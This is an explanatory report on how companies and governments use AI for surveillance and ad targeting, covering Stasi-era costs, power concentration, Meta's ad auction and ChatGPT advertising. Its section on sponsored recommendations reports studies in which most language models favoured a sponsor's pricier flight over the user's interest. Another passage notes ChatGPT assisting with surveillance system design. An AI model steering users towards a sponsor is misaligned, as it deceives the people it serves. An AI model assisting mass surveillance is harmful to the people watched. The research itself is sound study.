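# Why companies and governments build AI to watch and steer people, and how this could concentrate power

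## What surveillance costs, who pays for it, and why power has depended on cooperation

Surveillance is the systematic collection and analysis of information about people in order to influence, manage or police them. Advertising companies do it to predict and influence what people buy. Police forces and intelligence agencies do it to solve crimes, prevent attacks and, in many countries, keep track of the government's opponents. All of these organizations have used computers for decades to store and sort records. In the 2020s they also began to buy large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. These models can take over much of the work of understanding what people say to each other.

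Control means changing what people do, by persuasion, by sorting them for different treatment, or by force. It ranges from mild forms, such as an advertisement a company picks for one person, to severe ones, such as an arrest. Steering people usually requires knowing something about them first. Watching people can also change their behavior by itself. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) argues that it leads them to censor themselves and conform, which makes them easier to control.

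The security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance from spying within the broad definition. In *AI and Spying*, Schneier (2026) writes that a private detective who puts someone under surveillance reports where the person went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while a detective who spies on them reports what was said. Phones and payment cards long ago made it cheap to record movements and purchases, but monitoring conversations stayed expensive because somebody still had to listen. Language models can draw conclusions even from material that contains no conversation. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) gives the example of working out from a photograph where someone took it.

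### Power to get things done and power over people

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist, a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. This covers both the power to get things done and political power, which 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* treats separately, and an actor can have one without the other. Large undertakings have always needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. The organisers have to pay these people and persuade them that the work is acceptable. A company that could do the same work with AI could get far more done with far fewer people. To rule anyone, it would still have to use that capacity against an institution, for instance by seizing it, becoming too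 rich for it to restrain, or keeping the public from understanding what was going on.

Power concentration is a shift of the ability to decide outcomes towards a few people whom others cannot check. It comes in degrees, and Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for cases that meet three conditions together:

- AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, for example because nobody else has models or chips as good as theirs.
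- They use that power to disempower a majority of people severely, whether politically, economically, by force, or through control of what people know.
- The arrangement entrenches itself, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

The third condition is hard to meet. A police force that can follow every car in a city has gained power over the residents, but the gain is reversible if the city council can cancel the contract next year. Most surveillance products fall well short of the extreme case, and the useful question is which of the conditions they make easier to meet.

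### Who pays

Advertisers pay for a better chance of a sale, so a company that predicts behaviour more accurately has a more valuable product to sell them. The companies say that users get free services in return, and advertisements for things they might want. How far a firm goes depends partly on what the data are worth. Google once used the content of Gmail messages to choose advertisements and later stopped. Schneier thinks it stopped almost certainly because marketers learned too little from keywords, and he expects the practice to return in some form once software can understand the messages. He is inferring Google's motives, but the incentive he describes is real, because advertisers are the customers and will ask for whatever works.

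Governments buy surveillance systems to keep people safe, and some also buy them to keep people obedient. They say the systems prevent terrorism and help solve and deter crime. Warburton, who criticises the trend in *Welcome to our terrifying surveillance state*, grants that cameras may deter some crime and that digital tracking is convenient. Spiekermann (2014), in *The Stasi and the HV A*, quotes a comparison between East Germany's secret police, whose aim was "securing the power of one party", and Western services, whose task is to protect citizens "or at least act as though" they do. Both aims require much the same equipment, so a purchase seldom reveals which one the buyer has. In March 2025 the US State Department launched a programme that uses AI to help review the social media of tens of thousands of student visa holders, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and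 surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025). The programme could serve border security or police opinion, depending on what the reviewers look for.

The people being watched have little say as customers. In a 2023 Pew Research Center poll that Yank-Jacobs cites, 81% of Americans were concerned about how companies used their data, and 71% about how the government used it. But 61% doubted that anything they could do would make a difference.

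### Why watching people took so many people

East Germany shows how much labor surveillance took when people had to do it. By 1988 the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the German agency that kept its files. *The Stasi*, a history based on those files, puts the two groups together at about one in fifty of the country's 13 million adults.

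Even this was not enough for the Stasi to read everything. In 1989 its department for opening mail had just over 500 staff in Berlin and three times as many in the districts, writes the historian Arno Polzin in the Bundesarchiv's *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*. An internal Stasi thesis credited one reader with about 800 items a day. Polzin doubts that anyone could keep that up, because the handwriting varied and the list of things to look for kept growing. Machines for steaming letters open and gluing them shut could have handled up to 1,000 letters a shift in each district, but the ministry lacked the staff to run them and read the contents. It could also have tapped up to 4,000 telephone calls at once, but had far too few people to evaluate them.

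Later agencies had better machines but met the same limit. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had spent billions of dollars by the time Edward Snowden revealed its bulk data collection in 2013, but it could point to only one success, the discovery of an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball (2026), who reported on the Snowden files at the time, says in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the agency collected more than it could analyse. He adds that London has cameras everywhere but hardly anyone watches the footage.

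### The cost of reading a million people's messages

A rough calculation shows how far language models move this limit. Suppose a million people each send 50 messages a day, with an average of 15 words per message. Together they would write 750 million words a day.

Human readers would need 3 million minutes, or 50,000 hours, to do the reading at 250 words a minute, the speed *Doing business with chatbots* uses for a similar estimate. That is 6,250 people reading for eight hours without a break, every day of the year. At an assumed $20 an hour, they would cost $1 million a day. Covering all 13 million East German adults at the same rate would take about 81,000 readers on duty, not far short of the Stasi's entire full-time staff.

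Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a fragment of text of about 0.75 words by the same source's estimate, so 750 million words make about a billion tokens. Suppose too that the model processes each person's day as one batch and writes a 50-token note about it, which adds 50 million tokens of output. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company's price list as of November 2026, gives the rates for its two newest models, and an OpenAI rate card for business customers gives the rate for the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna.

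| Reader | Price | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 6,250 people | $20 an hour (assumed) | $1,000,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 per million tokens read, $40 per million written | $10,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 read, $10 written | $2,500 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 read, $0.50 written | $125 |

Sol, the middle option, costs a quarter of a cent per person per day, about a four-hundredth of what the human readers cost. It would still be much cheaper if the assumptions were considerably wrong. If Sol reasoned at length before each note and produced another 1,000 tokens per person, it would cost $12,500 a day, an eightieth of the wage bill. A buyer who can wait up to eight hours for the answers gets 40% off. Prices have also been falling. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, records a cut in July 2026 from $1.00 to $0.20 per million tokens read for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's successor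 costs half the reduced price.

Using AI to monitor video costs more than using it to monitor text, which a mid-sized police force could already afford. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, from March 2026, estimates that having a model look at one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year. The episode assumes that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year, which would cut the cost to $300 million in two years.

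All of this covers only reading messages, which an agency must first obtain. The East German post office had to hand all mail to the Stasi, according to Museum für Kommunikation Frankfurt's *Schaubild Postkontrolle*. Today companies hold most private messages, often in encrypted form that they cannot read, and an agency has to force companies to hand messages over, buy them, or break in. Somebody also has to build the system, although a model can help with that too. In the tests behind *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), ChatGPT complied with 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance, and it treated the design of a system to recognise faces in 500 camera feeds at once as a routine technical question.

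The larger omission is the cost of investigating false alarms. Suppose that 100 of the million people are planning an attack and that the model wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others. Every day it would produce about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 true ones. If each alarm takes an hour to investigate, the agency needs about 1,250 investigators, who at $20 an hour would cost 80 times as much as Sol did. *ReadingMachine* (2026), which describes a system for analysing large collections of documents, reports a similar problem outside surveillance. Once reading is cheap, people who can interpret the findings and act on them become the scarce resource. US immigration enforcement seems to have found this too. According to Quartz's *The AI surveillance state isn’t coming. It’s here*, it has budgeted for 28 full-time analysts at two sites to monitor social media around the clock, alongside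 its automated tools.

An agency can shrink this remaining workforce by having a better model reread the flagged messages, which costs next to nothing, or by accepting the mistakes. Police who must convince a court need an investigator for every alarm, but a government that only wants to refuse a visa or block an account can leave the decision to software. Cheap automated reading therefore most helps agencies that nobody holds to account. Schneier points out that an agency with stored messages can also search for people who have discussed a subject over the past month or who plan to attend a protest, even if it suspected nobody beforehand.

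### Why rulers have needed cooperation

Rulers and executives have also needed many people to carry out their orders, and any of those people could refuse. Stead and Hobbs note that a head of state has had to keep the support of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, who could otherwise stage a coup, and that a chief executive has had to keep the support of a board. Ordinary people have had leverage because the state and the economy needed them as workers, customers and soldiers, and an order fails when enough of them refuse. Dwarkesh Podcast cites the East German border guards who did not shoot at the crowds in 1989, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report an attack. Petrov's case is one of good judgement under pressure, but it also depended on having a person in the chain who could decide otherwise. The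 Innovator's *Focus On AI* summarises an argument by legal analysts that automated systems lack the hesitation soldiers may feel before firing on civilians. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI ran the army and the economy, strikes and uprisings would lose their force, since people would have no labour to withhold.

No country has automated to that extent, and rulers' need for cooperation never reliably protected people. The Stasi, for example, had 189,000 collaborators. Relying on people did expose rulers to the risk that they would refuse to cooperate. That risk grew as more people had to take part, but it could go unrealized for forty years.

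Each system that advertisers and governments pay for therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the incentive to build the system produces the intended capability. The NSA had the money and the motive, but for years it gathered data it could not use. The second is whether the capability shifts power, so that fewer people decide and the rest lose the means to check them. The Stasi knew a great deal about East Germany, but its minister, Erich Mielke, complained to parliament in November 1989 that the leadership had not always heeded its reports, and two months later citizens stormed the Stasi's headquarters.

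## Meta's advertising system: why better prediction pays

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, took in $63.06 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, out of $64.60 billion in total revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). In its results for the quarter, Meta (2026) reported that 3.64 billion people used at least one of its apps on an average day in September. That is an average of roughly $17 in advertising revenue per daily user over three months. How much an advertiser will pay to reach someone depends on how Meta's software predicts that person will respond to the ad.

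### How Meta chooses an advertisement

Whenever a space for an ad comes up in someone's feed, Meta holds an ad auction, which is the automatic sale, in a fraction of a second, of the chance to show one person one advertisement. AdExchanger's *Meta Has A New Ad Ranking System Built On LLMs* describes a choice among tens of millions of ads, which Meta makes in stages:

1. A retrieval system called Andromeda cuts the tens of millions down to a shortlist of ads the person might like.
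2. A larger, slower ranking model estimates how likely this person is to do what each advertiser wants, such as click, install an app or buy something. This probability is the estimated action rate.
3. The system multiplies that rate by the advertiser's bid, the amount the advertiser is willing to pay for the action.
4. It adds a score for the quality of the ad. Marin Software's *How to Structure for Scale on Facebook* explains that the score draws on signs such as how often people hide the ad.
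5. The ad with the highest total wins and appears on the screen.

Dotidot's *Meta Ads auction*, a guide for advertisers, gives the rough formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

Suppose two shoe shops want to show an ad to the same person. Shop A offers Meta twice as much per sale as shop B does, but the person has been reading about running, and shop B sells running shoes.

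| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Bid for one purchase | $40 | $20 |
| Estimated action rate | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Bid × rate | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| Ad quality (assumed equal) | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Total value | $0.25 | $0.35 |

Shop B wins even though it bid half as much as shop A. Jon Loomer (2025), who teaches Facebook advertising, describes the same situation and explains that if the highest bid always won, rich advertisers with terrible ads would fill the feed. Meta also has a more direct reason for the rule. If it showed shop A's ad to a thousand such people, five would buy, and those sales would be worth $200 to Meta at shop A's bid. Showing them shop B's ad instead would bring fifteen sales, worth $300 at shop B's bid.

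### Why each fact about a person has a price

The estimated action rate is the only part of the formula that depends mainly on what Meta knows about the person. A small change to the example shows what that knowledge is worth. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 people looked at running shoes this week. Those 100 would buy from the shoe ad 5% of the time, and the other 900 would buy 0.2% of the time. The shop bids $20 per sale, a supermarket's ad is worth 10 cents whoever sees it, and both ads have the same quality.

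If Meta cannot tell the 100 from the rest, it must use the average rate of 0.68%. The shoe ad is then worth 13.6 cents per person, so it beats the supermarket's ad for every showing, and the 1,000 showings are worth $136 to the advertiser. If Meta knows who looked at shoes, it shows those 100 people the shoe ad, which is worth $1 per person, and shows the other 900 the supermarket's ad, for a total of $190. This knowledge adds $54, or about 40%, without anyone seeing more ads.

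Meta's share of the $54 depends on how much advertisers compete. In an auction where the winner pays only enough to beat the runner-up, a single shoe shop could reach those 100 valuable people for about 10 cents each, and Meta would earn less than before. With several shoe shops and several supermarkets bidding, the price rises close to the full value. Personal data therefore earns more for a company with many advertisers, like Meta, than for a smaller firm with the same data.

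Meta runs this auction on its own computers. Other ad systems send details about the person to outside bidders, and some of that data ends up on sale to governments.

### The models that make the predictions

The Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM, is the largest of Meta's ad models. It is too big to run in the moment between opening an app and seeing an ad, so engineers train hundreds of smaller models to imitate its predictions and reuse what it has learned. These smaller models rank the ads. In its first account of GEM, Meta (2025) said it trained the model on how people interact with ads and ordinary posts, and on attributes such as age and location. The model takes in a person's clicks, views and other actions as a sequence of up to thousands of events, which preserves the order in which their interests developed.

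*Training GEM at LLM Scale* (Meta, 2026) reports that GEM had trillions of parameters in the tables that represent things like users and ads, and billions more in the network that does the calculating. Meta trained it on several thousand of the newest graphics chips, using four times as much computation as a year earlier. Facebook, Instagram and Reels used to have separate prediction systems, but *Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of GEM that serves as a single central model and learns from all three. What someone watches on Instagram can therefore improve a prediction about them on Facebook, an advantage that a competitor with one app cannot copy.

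Meta has also added language models, one of which labels each ad with attributes such as brand, colour and style, based on its text and images. The system can then use existing data about people who buy bicycle parts to decide who should see a new ad for bicycle pedals. Previously, Meta had to show the ad to people and wait for results.

Meta measures success mostly in conversions, meaning purchases, sign-ups or other actions that an advertiser asked for. The first gains it reported from GEM were modest, with conversions up 5% on Instagram and 3% in the Facebook feed in the second quarter of 2025. Meta (2026) reported that a separate ranking model, launched on Instagram in late 2025, raised conversions by 3% among the users it covered. In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported that GEM had raised conversions by 18.9% and the rate of clicks on ads by 12%.

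These numbers are hard to interpret. Rijo (2026), in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*, points out that Meta gives no baseline or period for the 18.9% and does not say whether it comes from a controlled test. Advertisers cannot check it in their own accounts. Yet Matt Steiner, the Meta vice-president in charge of the ad systems, told AdExchanger that choosing an audience matters less and less because the models do it better. Advertisers who accept this view let Meta make a decision they used to make themselves, and rely on Meta to tell them how well it worked.

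Meta's financial results provide a rough outside check. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, which together explain almost all of its 26% revenue growth. Prices should rise if each showing produces more sales, but they would also rise if more advertisers competed for the same space. The results therefore fit Meta's account without confirming the size of the gain.

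### Does advertising pay for AI?

Meta's capital spending in the same quarter was $34.91 billion, nearly double that of a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). The business generated $32.79 billion in cash. Advertising supplies about 98% of Meta's revenue, so it paid for nearly all of this investment. Meta could easily cover the remaining gap of about $2 billion from its $82 billion in reserves. The company expects to invest $135 to $145 billion in 2026.

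Some of Meta's advertising money goes back into the ad system, where the company says the returns are already substantial. Much of the rest goes to general-purpose AI that is well beyond what the ad system needs and does not yet pay for itself. AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs* reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's personal assistant, Muse, within about two months of its launch, but that Muse was still losing money. Meta told investors that its spending on frontier models would take longer to produce returns than its spending on the core business.

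Investors who dislike this have little power to stop it, because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of the votes through a special class of shares. In October 2026 the board approved a new class of non-voting shares, which Meta can sell to raise money or use to pay staff without weakening his control. The board gave his continued leadership as one of its reasons. Courts and state governments have been a stronger check. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18.59 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health. The penalty is very large, though it is less than one month of Meta's advertising revenue.

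### What tracking is worth to advertisers

A conversion count includes people who would have bought anyway, so by itself it doesn't measure how much an ad influenced people. Someone who has already put shoes in an online basket, for example, gets a high estimated action rate. If they see a shoe ad and then buy the shoes, the ad looks successful even if it made no difference. To find out what an ad caused, a researcher has to withhold it from some people at random and compare their purchases with everyone else's.

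Nils Wernerfelt, Anna Tuchman, Bradley Shapiro and Robert Moakler did this on a large scale in a 2022 working paper, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*. Offsite data is what Meta learns from other companies' websites and apps, for example that a person bought something after clicking. The experiments covered more than 70,000 advertisers and used a comparison group that did not see the ads to measure how many purchases the ads caused. For a small random share of users, Meta then delivered the same campaigns without offsite data. It aimed them at people likely to click, because it can observe clicks on its own apps, rather than at people likely to buy.

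Losing offsite data raised the median cost of gaining one additional customer by 37%, from $43.88 to $60.19. The loss appeared to hurt small advertisers more, which supports Meta's frequent argument that tracking helps small businesses. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, and only Meta could have run the experiment. The result also applies to a small share of ads losing the data. If every advertiser lost it at once, bids would fall and the cost of a customer might rise by less.

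A single ad has little effect. At an assumed price of $10 per thousand showings, the $43.88 spent to gain one customer who would not otherwise have bought buys almost 4,400 showings. Tracking lowers that cost considerably, so an industry of Meta's size has a strong reason to pay for tracking.

People who dislike tracking have had the most success when another powerful company took their side. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Many users refused, and Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Meta (2026) still tells investors that its dependence on data signals and on mobile operating systems it does not control is a risk.

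### Using conversations with an AI assistant

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used what people write or say to its own assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see. The company announced the change in October 2025, when more than a billion people a month were using the assistant. It gave the example of a person who chats about hiking and later sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for boots.

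This data is unusually good for the auction. In the shoe example, Meta had to wait until someone looked at shoes. A person who asks an assistant how to train for a first marathon reveals the same interest earlier, and the reason for it. Schneier's distinction between recording what people do and listening to what they say applies here, except that the listener also takes part in the conversation. OpenAI also sees commercial value in these conversations and has begun to sell advertising in ChatGPT.

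Meta said that it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads. It also said that it would use WhatsApp chats with the assistant for other apps only if the person had linked the accounts. Meta has not explained how it treats conversations that touch on the listed topics indirectly, such as a request for halal recipes, which is about cooking but can also indicate the cook's religion.

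Users cannot opt out, though they can adjust their general ad preferences or stop using the assistant, which Meta has built into the search bars and message lists of its apps. The change did not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, where privacy law is stricter. Meta runs its services there without this data, so the product does not need it, even though it is profitable for the company.

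### Surveillance capitalism and its critics

The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff gave the best-known explanation of where such incentives lead in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). In her account, internet companies at first used records of people's behaviour to improve their services. Around 2001, under pressure from investors after the dot-com crash, Google discovered that it could use the records it did not need for improving services to predict who would click on an ad. Zuboff calls these extra records behavioural surplus. She says companies took them without really asking, used them to make predictions and sold those to other businesses.

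Competition then pushed companies to make better predictions, which required more data, and more personal data, from phones, homes and cars. Eventually, Zuboff argues, they found that the most reliable way to predict behaviour is to shape it. She says they began to steer people towards profitable outcomes, and acquired a new kind of power over them that does not depend on violence. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game that led players to businesses that had paid for visitors. Another is an experiment in which Facebook altered the emotional tone of almost 700,000 people's feeds without telling them.

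Meta's own documents support most of what the theory says about collection and prediction. GEM, Meta's advertising model, learns from ordinary posts as well as ads and uses more and more data and computation, and the company has moved from collecting clicks to collecting conversations. The evidence for the theory's last step, that prediction leads to control, is much weaker. In Facebook's emotion experiment, for example, people who saw fewer positive posts used only about 0.1% fewer positive words in their own.

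The writer Cory Doctorow made this objection in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). He thinks Zuboff believes too much of what advertising companies tell their customers, and that much of what looks like persuasion is just finding people who were already interested. Experiments largely support him. When eBay stopped buying search ads for its own name, Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through free search results. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 US election, and found effects close to zero on turnout, political knowledge and opinions of the candidates.

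However, a company can also exercise control without persuading anyone, by sorting people and treating them differently. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues showed this in 2019 by buying job ads on Facebook. Although they had requested the same audience for every ad, Facebook showed the lumber job ads to an audience that was 90% male and the supermarket cashier ads to one that was 85% female. The system had estimated who would respond and shown the ads accordingly, as the auction formula requires. The people who never saw the lumber ads could not object, because they did not know what they had missed. Such sorting seems a better-supported worry than mind control, and more accurate prediction could make it worse.

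Doctorow also argues that the real problem is monopoly. A company with few competitors can treat its users badly because they have nowhere else to go, and it can spend its profits to keep it that way. He would break up the largest firms and force them to let users of rival services communicate with their own. In November 2025, however, a US federal judge ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had failed to prove that Meta holds a monopoly, since it competes with TikTok and YouTube. But TikTok and YouTube also depend on targeted advertising, and competition among the three has not produced a popular service that collects little data. More competition would give users alternatives and reduce any one executive's power, but on its own it would not make personal data less valuable.

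Defenders of the system say that people get a good bargain. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers offered Americans money to give up Facebook for a month. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and about $38 when they repeated the offer in 2017. Either sum is a lot for a free service, even allowing for Americans being worth more to advertisers than most users, and a subscription would exclude many of the poorer people who use it now. But the amount people demand to give something up doesn't always reflect how much it benefits them. In 2018 Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Those who left became slightly happier on average, and afterwards they asked for less money to stay away.

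## Advertising in ChatGPT: what happens when an assistant is paid by advertisers

Unlike Meta, which added an assistant to an existing advertising business, OpenAI had the assistant first. In 2026, it began selling advertisements in ChatGPT, which more than a billion people use each week. People tell ChatGPT about their debts and marriages, and many ask it what to buy. Advertisers would pay for that personal information and for influence over ChatGPT's recommendations, but OpenAI says it sells neither.

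### From Altman's objections to a $2 billion business

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, 2026). He also warned that it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people which product to buy or where to go on holiday (The Decoder, *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*).

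On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would carry ads after all. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists the promises people now judge the company by. Ads would not influence answers, and advertisers would not see conversations or buy users' data. Users could turn off personalisation and would always have some way to avoid ads. OpenAI also promised not to optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT. The first ads appeared on 9 February, for adults in the United States on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans have no ads.

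OpenAI needed the money from ads. In the third quarter of 2026 it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, and only about 8.5% of its weekly users paid, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

ChatGPT's advertising revenue grew quickly. Its annualised run rate, which is the current pace of revenue scaled up to a full year, was roughly $100 million about six weeks into the pilot, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of sponsored recommendations. By 31 August it had reached $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to Geo News in *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026), though some may have stopped buying ads by then. The newest figures come from OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah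 Friar, quoted by Gupta in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*. Friar said in early December that the rate had reached $2 billion and then, less than a month later, touched $3 billion on Cyber Monday. She warned against reading much into one day of heavy shopping. A $3 billion rate means that OpenAI took in about $8 million from ads that day.

OpenAI's ad business is still small next to Meta's. At $2 billion a year, it earns less than $2 from each of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI counted in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), while Meta earns almost $70 from each daily user. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because daily users see more ads than weekly users. But even a quarter of Meta's rate would bring OpenAI about $20 billion a year, so it has a lot to gain from making its ads work better.

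### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

Two of OpenAI's engineers, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, described the system in a blog post on 21 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* together give the main steps:

1. A language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation, works out what the person might want to buy, and writes one or more search queries. If personalisation is on, it also uses information from past conversations that OpenAI does not class as sensitive.
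2. The system turns the context into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It then retrieves the ads whose numbers lie nearest.
3. The language model nominates candidates from among these ads.
4. Other checks score the candidates for relevance and likely engagement. Filters remove duplicates, ads that break a policy, and ads whose budget has run out.
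5. An auction picks the winner and sets the price.
6. A last check can withhold an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise another model writes a neutral introduction, and the labelled ad appears below the answer.

The process can also end without an ad, which the engineers count as a success. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* differs on one point, reporting that the orchestrator, rather than the auction, makes the final decision.

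Unlike an ordinary keyword search, the orchestrator can connect separate requests. In an example from the engineers' post, someone asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products. The orchestrator can combine the two into a query for shoes suited to a hiking trip, even though the person never linked them. The ad can also appear in a later conversation. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's ads, told AdExchanger that if the shoes went on sale a few days later, the person might see the discount while asking how to revise a work email.

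As at Meta, the highest bid doesn't always win. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes a relevance-weighted second-price auction, in which the winner pays only what it takes to beat the runner-up. Suppose one shoe company bids $5 per click and has a relevance score of 0.4, while another bids $3 and scores 0.8. Multiplying each bid by its relevance score gives 2.0 for the first company and 2.4 for the second, so the second wins. In the standard form of this auction, it pays $2.50 per click, because any lower bid would have lost. Companies therefore gain little by bidding less than a click is worth to them, so OpenAI learns from their bids how much they value its users' attention.

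The services, models and code that choose ads are separate from those that write answers, so a fault in the ad system doesn't delay a reply. OpenAI says the separation also keeps advertisers from influencing what ChatGPT writes.

### What advertisers receive, and what OpenAI receives from them

ChatGPT advertisers get totals for how often an ad appeared, how many people clicked, what it cost and how many bought something. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said advertisers would not get chats, chat histories, memories or personal details. Vijaye Raji, OpenAI's chief technology officer for applications, told Adweek that advertisers should not expect reports on users' prompts or the intentions OpenAI infers from them. Google tells its advertisers more, since its reports for some AI searches include an approximation of what the user wanted.

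Advertisers also send data to OpenAI. Many install OpenAI's Pixel, a tracking tool for their websites, or use a similar connection called the Conversions API, so that OpenAI can count the sales that follow a click. By August, advertisers in most campaigns were paying for clicks or aiming for outcomes such as purchases. With the data advertisers send, OpenAI can know both what people discussed and what they then bought, while a shop knows only about the purchase.

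A click can still reveal something about a person's conversation to an advertiser. Advertisers can describe the kinds of conversation in which they want their ad to appear, and they can see from tags in the web address which ad brought a visitor. If a shop writes an ad for people expecting their first baby, it can guess that someone who clicks on it was discussing a pregnancy. The guess is less certain because OpenAI treats these descriptions as hints and doesn't guarantee where an ad will appear. OpenAI has also promised guardrails against very narrow targeting.

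Users can switch personalisation off, delete the data used for ads, or avoid ads on the free plan by accepting fewer messages a day. Defaults matter because many people never open the settings. AdExchanger describes personalisation as opt-in, but according to Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers*, it is on unless users switch it off. OpenAI's promise that users "can turn off personalization" fits Digiday's version better. OpenAI is not initially offering personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

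### What language models can do for a sponsor

Some researchers have tested designs that OpenAI says it does not use. In April 2026 Wu and co-authors studied how 23 leading models handle a conflict between the user and a sponsor. They gently instructed the models to favour sponsored products, as a company running an assistant might. When a user wanted a flight, most of the models recommended the sponsored one, even though it cost about twice as much.

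*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the test on ten open-source models and two OpenAI models, and added four short requests that users could make to protect themselves. The most effective request, about thirty tokens long, asked for a table. It cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average among the open-source models, and to zero in the two OpenAI models, probably because a table puts the two prices side by side. The request is easy to make, but people who don't suspect a sponsor have no particular reason to make it.

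Tang and co-authors (2025) put personalised ads inside a chatbot's answers. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result: people often failed to notice the ads when they weren't disclosed, and when they were, people trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive. This gives companies an incentive to hide ads, because labelling them reduces users' trust, while hiding them does so only if users find out.

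Meguellati and colleagues also ran two experiments on how well language models write ads. In the first, 400 people compared ads aimed at particular personality traits, some written by human experts and some by a language model. Shown the two side by side, people chose the model's ad 51.1% of the time, which is no better than chance. The second experiment, with 800 people, used four general persuasion techniques, such as citing an authority or saying that supplies are limited. People preferred the AI's ads by 59.1% to 40.9%, and their preference was strongest for appeals to authority, where 63% chose the AI's ad. Support for the AI's ads was 21.2 percentage points lower among people who correctly identified them as AI-written, although people still preferred the AI's ads overall.

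Nobody in these experiments spent any money, and liking an ad doesn't mean someone will buy the product. The cost of writing ads may matter more to the industry. A language model can write a new ad for almost nothing, so even if its ads were only as good as those of human experts, it would be practical to write a different one for every conversation.

It's less clear that knowing the reader makes an ad more persuasive. In earlier research that Meguellati and colleagues review, GPT-4 out-argued people in about two-thirds of debates when it had demographic details about them. But in another study, GPT-4 already performed as well as professional political campaigners, and tailoring its messages added little on average. So personal data may be more useful for deciding who sees an ad than for wording it. That would match the evidence on Meta, where much of the apparent persuasion comes from finding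 people who were already interested.

### What the deployed products do

Since 30 October, OpenAI's system has been able to automatically rewrite an ad's headline and description to suit the conversation or the user's interests, unless the advertiser opts out, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default*. It can also send people to a different page of the advertiser's website. The advertiser doesn't approve each version and can't preview them all, so a user may see an ad that no one has read before. OpenAI has not shown how much this increases sales.

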